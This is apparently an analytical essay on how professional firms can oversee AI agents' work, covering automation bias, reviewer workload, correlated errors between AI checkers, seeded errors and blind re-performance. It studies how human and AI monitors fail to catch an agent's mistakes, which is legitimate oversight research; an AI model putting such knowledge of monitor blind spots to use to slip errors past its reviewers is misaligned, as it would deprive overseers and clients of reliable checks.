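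Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors notice the model's errors, but their other results make this doubtful. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed the advice 30% of the time, compared with 31% for those who saw almost no explanation. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. So the radiologists may have done better mostly because they had better advice.

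Similarly, in a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI predictions cut clinicians' accuracy from 73% to 62%. Adding explanations raised it only to 64%, which was not a significant improvement (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than solving the problem alone. That is probably why the audit agent in *DiscoveryAgent* helped so much. It could trace a claim to the analysis behind it and rerun that analysis, whereas a written explanation only gives the reader more of the same model's prose. An audit partner will therefore usually learn more from an agent's log than from its explanation.

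Statements of uncertainty help if they come from something other than the model that did the work. Meta AI, one of the chatbots tested in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, made high-confidence errors in 32% of its answers and rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested an outside signal. In the study, 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

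This trial is the best direct evidence that changing the reviewer's screen can reduce the harm from wrong advice. But its average combines cases with right and wrong advice, and because the doctors saw both signals together, the trial does not show which one worked. A green light on a wrong answer could also make reviewers less careful, as confident predictions did in the fact-checking experiment. A ranked list of alternatives, a possible way to express doubt, had the opposite effect on Spitzer's radiologists, who still gave the top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong.

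A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers miss different errors. If two people each find a third of the errors independently, together they find 56%. If they have the same training and read the same persuasive draft, the second may add almost nothing. A person and a machine are more likely to miss different errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study of 72 student research projects in which AI reviewers reliably caught problems in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context, which people are better placed to see. In another study, an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found that both had made errors. A firm could have its reviewers examine the points where two independent checks disagree, though this would not reveal errors that both checks had missed.

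Each reviewer needs a separate task. One might compare citations with the judgments while another looks for missing arguments. Otherwise, several people can handle the work without any of them checking it. This apparently happened in the small claims appeal, where a paralegal produced the research with AI, a consultant solicitor signed a statement of truth without checking the documents, and a director filed a written argument that she said she had not reviewed.

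Forced delays have the weakest support. Waiting was only one of the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, and their participants were not professionals. The Minnesota researchers advise lawyers not to use AI under artificially tight deadlines, which is a good reason to give reviewers enough time for their workload, but a forced delay doesn't give them anything specific to check. Wolfe's group also tried several ways to make searchers more cautious about rare targets. Most failed, but short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked, which is one argument for seeding errors in reviewers' work.

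### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green thinks relying on human reviewers is itself a danger. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend by saying that an official will catch the tool's mistakes. If the official misses them, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

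Something similar seems to be happening in law. Williams found that the New York courts' rules and guidance on AI repeatedly call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates, and require training, checklists and careful review in its place. Williams also cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. The policy didn't specify how much checking the task needed. The court ordered the lawyer to attend training on AI.

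Firms can design, test and improve review like any other procedure, and the traffic-light trial and the audit agents both suggest that better design helps. Green largely accepts this and objects mainly to oversight that nobody has tested. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it.

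His argument still applies to firms that point to a successful trial. The doctors in both Pakistani trials knew they were being studied, worked for about an hour, and saw planted errors in half their cases. A tax adviser might see one serious error a month, late on a Friday, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that the adviser will do worse. A traffic light may also lose its effect once people are used to it. So the firm needs to measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch in ordinary work with the current version of the agent. Without that measurement, it should assume that review will find few errors, and it should not use the agent if that would make it too dangerous, even if a reviewer signs off on the work.

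### When the AI does better without its reviewer

Testing may show that the agent is more accurate when nobody can overrule it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found this pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average the combination did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding the AI helped most when the people were better than the AI, while involving a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

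Results since then are mixed. In the trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Everett and colleagues used the same cases with a system designed for collaboration. Doctors using it scored 82% to 85% and the AI alone scored 87%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The better design nearly closed the gap, but the doctors still did not measurably improve on the AI's score.

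As agents improve, human review is more likely to make results worse, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Suppose an agent is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and its reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors. Review improves the results only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 40 of the 900 correct answers, or about 4%. If the agent is right in 990 cases and the reviewer corrects four of the ten errors, the reviewer must spoil fewer than four of the 990 correct answers, or 0.4%. Few professionals could overrule an agent that selectively. Firms tend to count the errors that reviewers catch, but they also need to count the correct answers that reviewers change.

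*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the same image. The researchers calculate that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

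There are good reasons not to apply this everywhere. In the same experiment, radiologists did better when they had contextual information about the patient, which the AI lacked. Written test cases also favour the AI, because everything relevant is on the page. In practice, a doctor can examine the patient, and an accountant may know that a client's business closed in March. Errors also differ in severity, and a reviewer who introduces ten trivial errors but prevents one disaster may be doing the job well. Where the law reserves the decision for a person, the firm cannot leave it to the AI.

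In the remaining cases, a professional who insists on the final word for its own sake is harming clients. The firm could let reviewers overrule the agent only when they can point to a fact it did not have or a source that contradicts it, and ask a second person to decide the dispute. If overruling the agent still lowers accuracy under these rules, the firm should stop reviewing individual answers for that task. The responsible person would then be accountable for the agent's use as a whole, and must keep the power to halt it. That power is still useful because a person who cannot tell which of a thousand answers is wrong may notice that fifty clients have complained.

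## Match the volume of agent work to the people who review it

A review that finds most errors takes time, and agents can produce work faster than a firm can hire people to check it. Suppose a firm's agents produce 600 items a day, and its ten reviewers each spend six hours a day checking them. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the reviewers can check only 180 of those items.

If the reviewers check everything, they have six minutes per item. If they keep to 20 minutes per item, they check 30% of the items and 420 go out unread each day. The firm could hold those items back, but after a five-day week it would have a backlog of 2,100, which would take the reviewers nearly 12 days to check.

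Suppose also that 2% of items are wrong, and that reviewers find 80% of the errors in the items they check for 20 minutes. The agents then make 12 errors a day. A random 30% sample contains 3.6 of them on average, and the reviewers find about three, so about nine errors reach clients each day.

Six-minute checks of every item would stop more errors than the sample if reviewers caught more than 24% of the errors. They might catch that share of misquoted figures, which take seconds to spot, but probably not of missing facts, which they can find only in the client's records. The firm should try both kinds of check on work with known errors before choosing. Quick checks also put a reviewer's approval on every item, so clients may assume that somebody read it properly.

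### What happened at a software company

The best evidence comes from software, where agents produce the most work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

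By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. AI probably does not explain all of this, because developers who used it gained only about 1.5-fold relative to colleagues in the same months. The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
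|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, since good code may need no comment, but reviewers did not give more written criticism as the amount of work grew.

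The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a firm that counts only the number of items could underestimate the review work. If the ten reviewers' items grew by the same proportion and took proportionally longer to check, the reviewers could cover only 17% of them instead of 30%.

The share of merged changes that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. But developers revert a change only when they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change completely. The share therefore leaves out unnoticed faults, faults that a later patch repaired, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. And if the share stays constant while a company merges three times as many changes, the number of reverts also triples.

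He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The same author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, but they could not tell from the data whether a fix was to the files the AI had changed. An accounting firm that judged its agents by the share of tax returns it later amended would have a similar problem, since a client who unknowingly overpays won't ask for an amendment.

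Developers elsewhere describe the same pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the survey respondents who could compare with the time before AI wrote code, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% said it had become easier. Forty-seven percent said reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common, and 19% said they had become less common.

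### The price of each option

The firm with ten reviewers has five main options. The table assumes that the 180 items with the highest risk scores contain half of the errors, and that a second AI can pick 180 items containing 70% of the errors. Both figures are hypothetical.

| Option | Errors stopped per day | Errors that escape | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents to 180 items | 2.9 of 3.6 | 0.7 | 420 fewer items a day |
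| Hire 24 more reviewers | 9.6 of 12 | 2.4 | 140 more hours of review a day |
| Check a random 30% | 2.9 of 12 | 9.1 | Most errors reach clients |
| Check the riskiest 30% | 4.8 of 12 | 7.2 | Errors in items that look safe go unread |
| Let a second AI choose 30% | 6.7 of 12 | 5.3 | Errors that both systems miss go unread |

Slowing the agents sacrifices much of the benefit the firm bought them for, but the firm can do it selectively, for instance by capping pension reports and leaving reminder letters alone. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose limiting AI-assisted research to what the people responsible can show they understand. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask them to explain it without AI's help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues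 argue that there is likely to be too much AI output for people to oversee long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

Hiring more reviewers is the simplest remedy. At these error and detection rates, reviewers check about 63 items for each error they find, which takes nearly 21 hours. If an hour of review costs the firm £50, stopping one error costs about £1,000. That is a small amount to pay to prevent a bad pension transfer, but far too much to prevent a typing mistake in a reminder letter.

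A firm can also reduce reviewers' load by having whoever instructed the agent check its work first. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers, and 49% said that authors who could not explain their own changes had become more common, while 26% said less common. Reviewers then have to do the authors' work. The developers rated moving checks back to authors and tools among the most helpful remedies.

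### Sampling at random and by risk

Random sampling does nothing for the items outside the sample. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among unreviewed items:

error rate among unreviewed items = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors in the reviewed items) ÷ (1 − share of items reviewed)

If the overall error rate is 2%, a random 30% sample contains about 30% of the errors, and the rate among the other items is still about 2%. If the riskiest 30% of items contain half the errors, the rate among the rest is about 1.4%.

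Random sampling does give a fair estimate of how often the agents are wrong. In 20 working days the ten reviewers would check 3,600 items and find about 58 errors. After allowing for errors the reviewers miss, the firm could estimate that the error rate is between about 1.5% and 2.5%. It could not estimate the overall rate from the riskiest items alone, because they contain more errors than the rest.

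The SRA's *Effective supervision guidance* lets supervisors monitor a "meaningful sample" of work. Whether a sample is meaningful depends on its purpose. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error at these rates, the firm would need to check about 186 items. A supervisor who checks ten items a month and finds no errors has learned very little.

Choosing the sample more cleverly may not improve the estimate much. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a standard test by the model's confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 checked answers. When each group was checked in proportion to its size, the typical error was about 2.5 percentage points. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Checking the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, because it used too many checks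 on small groups.

To stop more errors, the firm has to check the work where errors are likely or harmful. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should set priorities by the harm an error would do, the effort of checking, and whether they could correct it, as well as by the risk of error. On the paper's own benchmark, this ranking nearly tied with a ranking by risk alone on one main measure when reviewers could check a fifth of the answers. Its advantage on another measure depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers can act on. The argument still makes sense for professional work, where a likely error in a draft letter may matter less than an unlikely one in a court filing.

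Risk scores can miss confident mistakes, as the contract-selection tool could, so the firm should keep some random checks. It could use 150 of its daily checks on the riskiest items and 30 on a random selection of the others. Those 30 would stop few errors, but over a month they would cover 600 items rated as lower risk, probably enough for the firm to notice if the score had stopped working.

### Letting a second AI screen the work

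A second AI can read all of the agents' work, and AI reviewers are improving quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to public software, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. Counting only the five most serious findings in each review, the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average, so screening 600 items a day would cost about $1,800 at that price.

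Human reviewers score 50% on the benchmark only because half of its tasks use bugs that people caught before merging and half use bugs they found afterwards. The AI found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, people and the AI would have found 82.1% of all the bugs. The AI therefore helped with people's mistakes, but it was more likely to miss a bug if they had missed it too.

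These figures probably overstate how well the AI would screen a firm's own work. Its performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where fewer bugs were visible in the change itself and more required knowledge of the project. The benchmark also includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, and doesn't penalise false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, which a person would have to sort through. If a screen flags 300 items a day, the ten reviewers will again have too little time.

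Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty managing the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest people were the first to try it. Yet 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. So AI review may be worth having even if it doesn't save enough time for reviewers to keep up.

### Why two AI systems make the same mistakes

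A second AI is useful only if it notices errors the first one makes. Models from different companies often learn from similar data by similar methods, and some questions are hard for all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. They may therefore be worse at catching one another's mistakes, though they make fewer.

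Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how the overlap depends on accuracy and correlation. If two systems wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose one system accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims pass both systems. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models' written answers, about 2.1% pass both, or four times as many. In the worst case, the less accurate system accepts every false claim that the other accepts, so 5% pass both and the less accurate system adds nothing.

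A firm would often do better to choose the more accurate checker, whoever makes it, than to follow the usual advice and pick one from a different model family. In one of the study's tests, which read signals inside the models, using a different family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose slightly.

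Adding more AI reviewers has the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The panel was worth only about two independent votes, by this formula:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth only 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The judges were older models and the sentences were often ambiguous, so the numbers may not apply to contracts or tax returns. But a firm shouldn't treat agreement between several models as near proof that the work is correct.

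Evidence is mixed on whether adding a different model improves review. In a small experiment with 150 planted errors, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that one review by the model that wrote the work and one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come more from the outside model's ability than from its being a different model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that a second look at its own code helped OpenAI's Codex but not Anthropic's Claude, possibly because Claude had already checked more carefully. Some reviews replaced correct code with code that failed.

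Using a different kind of AI doesn't guarantee an independent check either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making judgements, and found that both kinds tended to be wrong in the same places. A check that does not use AI may be more independent. For example, an ordinary program can compare the income in a tax return with the client's bank records, and a fluent explanation won't affect the result.

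### How a firm can measure shared mistakes

To compare two screening systems, the firm needs a set of items whose errors it already knows. Suppose each system misses 30% of 200 known errors. If their misses were unrelated, about 18 errors would get past both systems. If 40 do, the correlation between their misses is about 0.52, and under Kohli's formula the pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent checks.

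When a firm uses one AI system to screen an agent's work, it should test the screen on errors the agent really made. The screen might catch 80% of the errors that people plant but only half of the agent's own. If the two sets of errors were otherwise equally hard to catch, that gap would suggest that the two systems share blind spots.

Firms can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers by giving two models a statement and its opposite, as Gorbett and colleagues do. A law firm could ask two systems separately whether "the lease lets the tenant renew" is true, and then whether "the lease does not let the tenant renew" is true. If both systems say yes both times, they share an error. This test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two systems that both reject the true statement and accept the false one give consistent answers, and someone has to read the lease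 to find those errors.

### Firms that changed who signs off

In March 2026, after several outages, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Its shopping site had failed for six hours in one of the outages, and an internal briefing had mentioned incidents linked to AI-assisted changes. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon disputed AI's role, saying that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause.

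The rule puts experienced people in charge of risky changes, but it makes the capacity problem worse unless those people get more time. If only three of the ten reviewers were senior and all 600 items needed their approval, each item would get less than two minutes. A firm that adds a senior sign-off should limit it to the riskiest work or relieve senior staff of other duties.

Other organisations disagree about whether people should review code at all. As Newman and colleagues describe, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from the Debian project require human review of every change. Under StrongDM's approach, nobody pretends that a person has checked everything, but the company relies entirely on its tests and other automated controls. A profession whose members must answer for individual pieces of work could not easily adopt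 this approach.

### Whether to limit the number of agents per supervisor

Several American rules limit how much one professional can supervise. Texas usually allows no more than seven nurses and physician assistants per prescribing doctor. Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, pays an anaesthetist for directing others only if they direct no more than four procedures at once. The anaesthetist must also examine each patient beforehand, take part in the most demanding stages and remain available for emergencies. Since 2016, rules for small drones have allowed a remote pilot to fly only one at a time unless the aviation regulator grants a waiver.

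The SRA sets no such number for solicitors. In its example of the ten neglected paralegals, the supervisor's full caseload mattered as much as the number of paralegals. *SRA Tells Firms To Match Oversight To Risk After Mazur* (Taddia, 2026) reports that supervisors may need to know about every file in some litigation.

Counting people works tolerably well as a measure of workload because a nurse or paralegal can do only so much in a day. Counting agents is almost meaningless because the same 600 items could come from one agent or from sixty. A firm could meet a limit of seven agents by merging the ones it has, without reducing their output.

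The Medicare rule is a better model because it limits the number of cases that may need the doctor at the same moment and specifies what the doctor must do in each. A firm could similarly limit how many live tasks one person oversees when agents take actions as they work, such as negotiating with a client's creditors. The limit would depend on how often the person needs to intervene and how quickly.

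For finished work, a firm can compare the hours of review its rules require with the hours its reviewers have. In the example, 600 items at 20 minutes each require 200 hours, but the reviewers have 60. Reviewers cannot comply with a rule that requires more than three times the hours they have, and a manager who knows this can hardly blame them for the errors that get through.

One advantage of a fixed ratio is that an inspector can check it easily. A firm that uses its own estimate of review time could make its reviewers' hours appear sufficient by claiming that a review takes six minutes instead of 20. It should therefore have to show what share of errors its reviewers find in the time it allows, and reduce the agents' output if that share is too low.

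## Check that reviewers can still catch errors

To learn what share of errors its reviewers find, a firm has to know where some of the errors are. It can plant errors in the work, or have someone redo part of it and compare the results. Most firms already have other figures, such as how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they spend on each file, but those are much easier to misread.

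### False threats in airport baggage

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that someone puts in work on purpose to test whether reviewers find it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports now use it on the largest scale.

The airport version is called *threat image projection*. As security staff screen luggage, software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the software added it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The system also alerts screeners when they miss an added image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries make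 the practice mandatory. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

The largest study of the method is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It covers 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who found more of the false threats also found more of the real ones. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the false threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

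However, the scores overstated how well screeners detect threats. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for false threats. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% on false threats should not be expected to find 90% of real ones. The score is better for comparing screeners or years than for estimating how many threats get through.

Some false threats are easy to spot because they look wrong. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 of these images. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. The flaws made little difference overall. Without the badly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

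Planting threats may also make screeners better at finding real ones, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a T, and pointed out the T afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

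A further experiment showed the limits of this. Students looked for either a T or an O, and for some of them every planted target was the same letter. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Later eye tracking suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen planted most often. Reviewing contracts is very different from finding letters on a screen, but a firm that plants only misquoted figures should expect its reviewers to get better at checking figures, and perhaps not at catching other errors.

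### Planting errors in professional work

A law firm that tests reviewers by planting a false sentence in a lease report needs a more careful procedure than an airport, because the sentence could be sent to the client. The fake bomb an airport uses to test a screener disappears when the screener presses a button.

The safest way to test reviewers is to plant errors in copies of the agent's work. Someone outside the review team copies a finished piece, introduces one error and records it in a register that reviewers can't see. The original stays on hold while the copy goes into the reviewer's queue, in a part of the system that cannot send anything out, even after approval. Once the reviewer has decided, the system reveals the planted error, deletes the copy and returns the original for a proper decision. At the end of each day, someone checks that every planted copy has been accounted for.

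Blocking the copy from leaving isn't quite enough, because reviewers act on what they read. A reviewer who finds an invoice missing may email the client to ask for it. A doctor who sees a false test result may call the patient. Firms can avoid this by using closed files, in which nothing remains to be done, and by disguising the names and dates.

Closed cases suit medicine particularly well. Becker and colleagues suggest mixing scans with known cancers into a radiologist's ordinary workload, which tests the radiologist without altering any current patient's record. An audit file must be a true record of the work, so planted working papers belong only in a copy of a completed audit. Lawyers have to keep planted errors away from anything with a court deadline, because a draft on hold could miss the deadline.

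The choice of errors matters as much as the procedure. If a firm plants only errors that reviewers caught in the past, it will test them on the kind they are good at. Complaints and repeated work are better sources because they include errors that reviewers missed. Some planted errors should be omissions, such as rental income deleted from a tax return. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended a large library of threats that represent what screeners need to find. Firms also need to replace their planted errors regularly. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images a year, and its screeners' scores still rose over time, possibly because they had started to recognise the images.

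It helps if someone other than the review team's manager chooses the errors, since easy errors make that manager look better. In Britain, the defence company QinetiQ has supported the false images for cabin baggage for more than 20 years, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. A law firm that used an outside contractor would have to protect client confidentiality, which is another reason to disguise the files.

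Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors but not where it plants them, and they need to treat every suspicion as real. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who see threats only in the false images may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no false threat in it. A tax reviewer could likewise flag an odd figure, learn that nobody planted it and move on without checking whether it is wrong.

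### What 48 out of 60 means

For example, the firm whose agents produce 600 items a day, 2% of them wrong, has ten reviewers who can give 180 items a day a 20-minute check. Over 20 working days, the firm plants 60 errors among the 3,600 items they check. The planted errors make up 1.6% of what the reviewers see, which is within the range airports use, and checking them takes 20 of the reviewers' 1,200 hours.

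The reviewers find 48 of the 60, a detection rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%.

The agents make 12 errors a day. If reviewers checked every item with the same care, between 1.4 and 3.8 of those errors would still get through. The table shows how the estimate would change if the firm had planted fewer or more errors.

| Planted errors found | 95% interval for the detection rate | Errors that would escape per day |
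|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 0.7 to 6.1 |
| 48 of 60 | 68% to 88% | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| 240 of 300 | 75% to 84% | 1.9 to 3.0 |

A firm learns almost nothing from ten seeds. Three hundred give a much better estimate but take 100 hours of review. A cautious firm with 60 results would use the bottom of the interval and assume that its reviewers miss about a third of errors.

This firm has time to check only 30% of its items. If it picks them at random, about nine errors a day still reach clients, nearly all in items that nobody checked. Better reviewing would hardly help until the firm has more reviewers or less work.

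The firm also needs the detection rate to estimate how often its agents are wrong. Reviewers find 58 genuine errors in a month, which is 1.6% of the items they check. A firm that never tested its reviewers would mistakenly report 1.6% as its agents' error rate.

All of this assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. They may be easier, as they were at the airport. Planting errors also raises the share of checked items that contain one from 2% to 3.6%, which may keep reviewers more alert. That is a benefit, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors if the firm stops planting them.

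The figure measures the team's performance, but it is weak evidence about any one reviewer, because each will have seen only about six planted errors. Even if all ten reviewers are equally good and each finds 80% of errors on average, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will miss three or more of their six. A manager who disciplined that person would be punishing them for bad luck.

Airports need far more data than this to judge individual screeners. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between people. Psychologists consider 0.7 the minimum for a first indication and recommend at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for someone. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images. At six planted errors a month, a reviewer at the firm would need nearly three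 years to see that many.

### Blind re-performance

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. *Re-performance* can find the others. A second professional repeats the task from the original documents, and someone compares the two results. The re-performance is blind if the second professional has seen neither the agent's work nor the reviewer's comments. Auditors already use re-performance to check their clients' calculations and controls.

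Re-performance measures the quality of the work clients receive if the firm samples at random from work it has already approved. It is the best available test for omissions because someone who starts from the client's records may find, for example, a rental property that neither the agent nor the reviewer mentioned.

Having a second professional redo the work also takes a lot of time. If each item takes an hour, redoing 300 would occupy all ten reviewers for five days. When the two results differ, a third person should decide which is wrong, without knowing who produced each one. In matters of judgement, such as the value of a house, both may be acceptable, so the firm has to say in advance how large a difference counts as an error. The second professional must also work without the agent, or they may copy its mistake.

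Suppose the firm repeats 300 approved items and finds no errors. That doesn't mean the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding nothing wrong in *n* random items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a simple approximation called the *rule of three*:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of items checked

With 300 clean items, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. At 600 items a day, a 1% rate would still mean six errors a day. One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The rule assumes that the second professional notices every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit after 300 clean items is 1.25%.

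Very low error rates are hard to demonstrate. To show that fewer than one item in a thousand is wrong, the firm would have to repeat about 3,000 items without finding an error. A few hundred checks are too few to support a claim of 99.9% accuracy.

Each method provides a check on the other. If reviewers checked every item and found 80% of errors, about 0.4% of approved work would be wrong. If re-performance showed that 1.5% was wrong, the planted errors were probably too easy, or reviewers were less careful than usual with the ordinary work.

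### Override rates and review times

The *override rate* is the share of the agent's work that reviewers change or reject. It costs almost nothing to collect because most systems record it anyway. It does show whether reviewers ever use their power to say no, and a sudden change is worth investigating. But a single figure can have opposite explanations. Counting only correct overrides, three firms might have these results for every 1,000 items:

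| Items with an error | Share that reviewers find | Overrides | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |

The firms in the last two rows have the same override rate, but one has a good agent and careful reviewers, while the other has a worse agent and reviewers who miss most of its errors. Likewise, a rate near zero could mean that the agent is perfect or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Firms can distinguish these cases only by planting errors or re-performing the work.

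A high override rate is no more reassuring, because some overrides are wrong. Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) describes a study by KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin of 523 KPMG staff in the United States who had been at the firm for 18 months or less. The researchers first had an AI agent work alone on tasks modelled on client work, then gave each person the same agent to work with. About half the staff did better than the agent alone, a quarter did about as well, and the other 24.1% did worse. This last group did challenge the agent, but often over irrelevant points or in ways that steered it wrong.

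If managers set a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it with trivial edits, such as changing commas. A firm learns more by asking a second person to judge a sample of overrides without knowing which version came from the agent. It can then count how often reviewers corrected an error and how often they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

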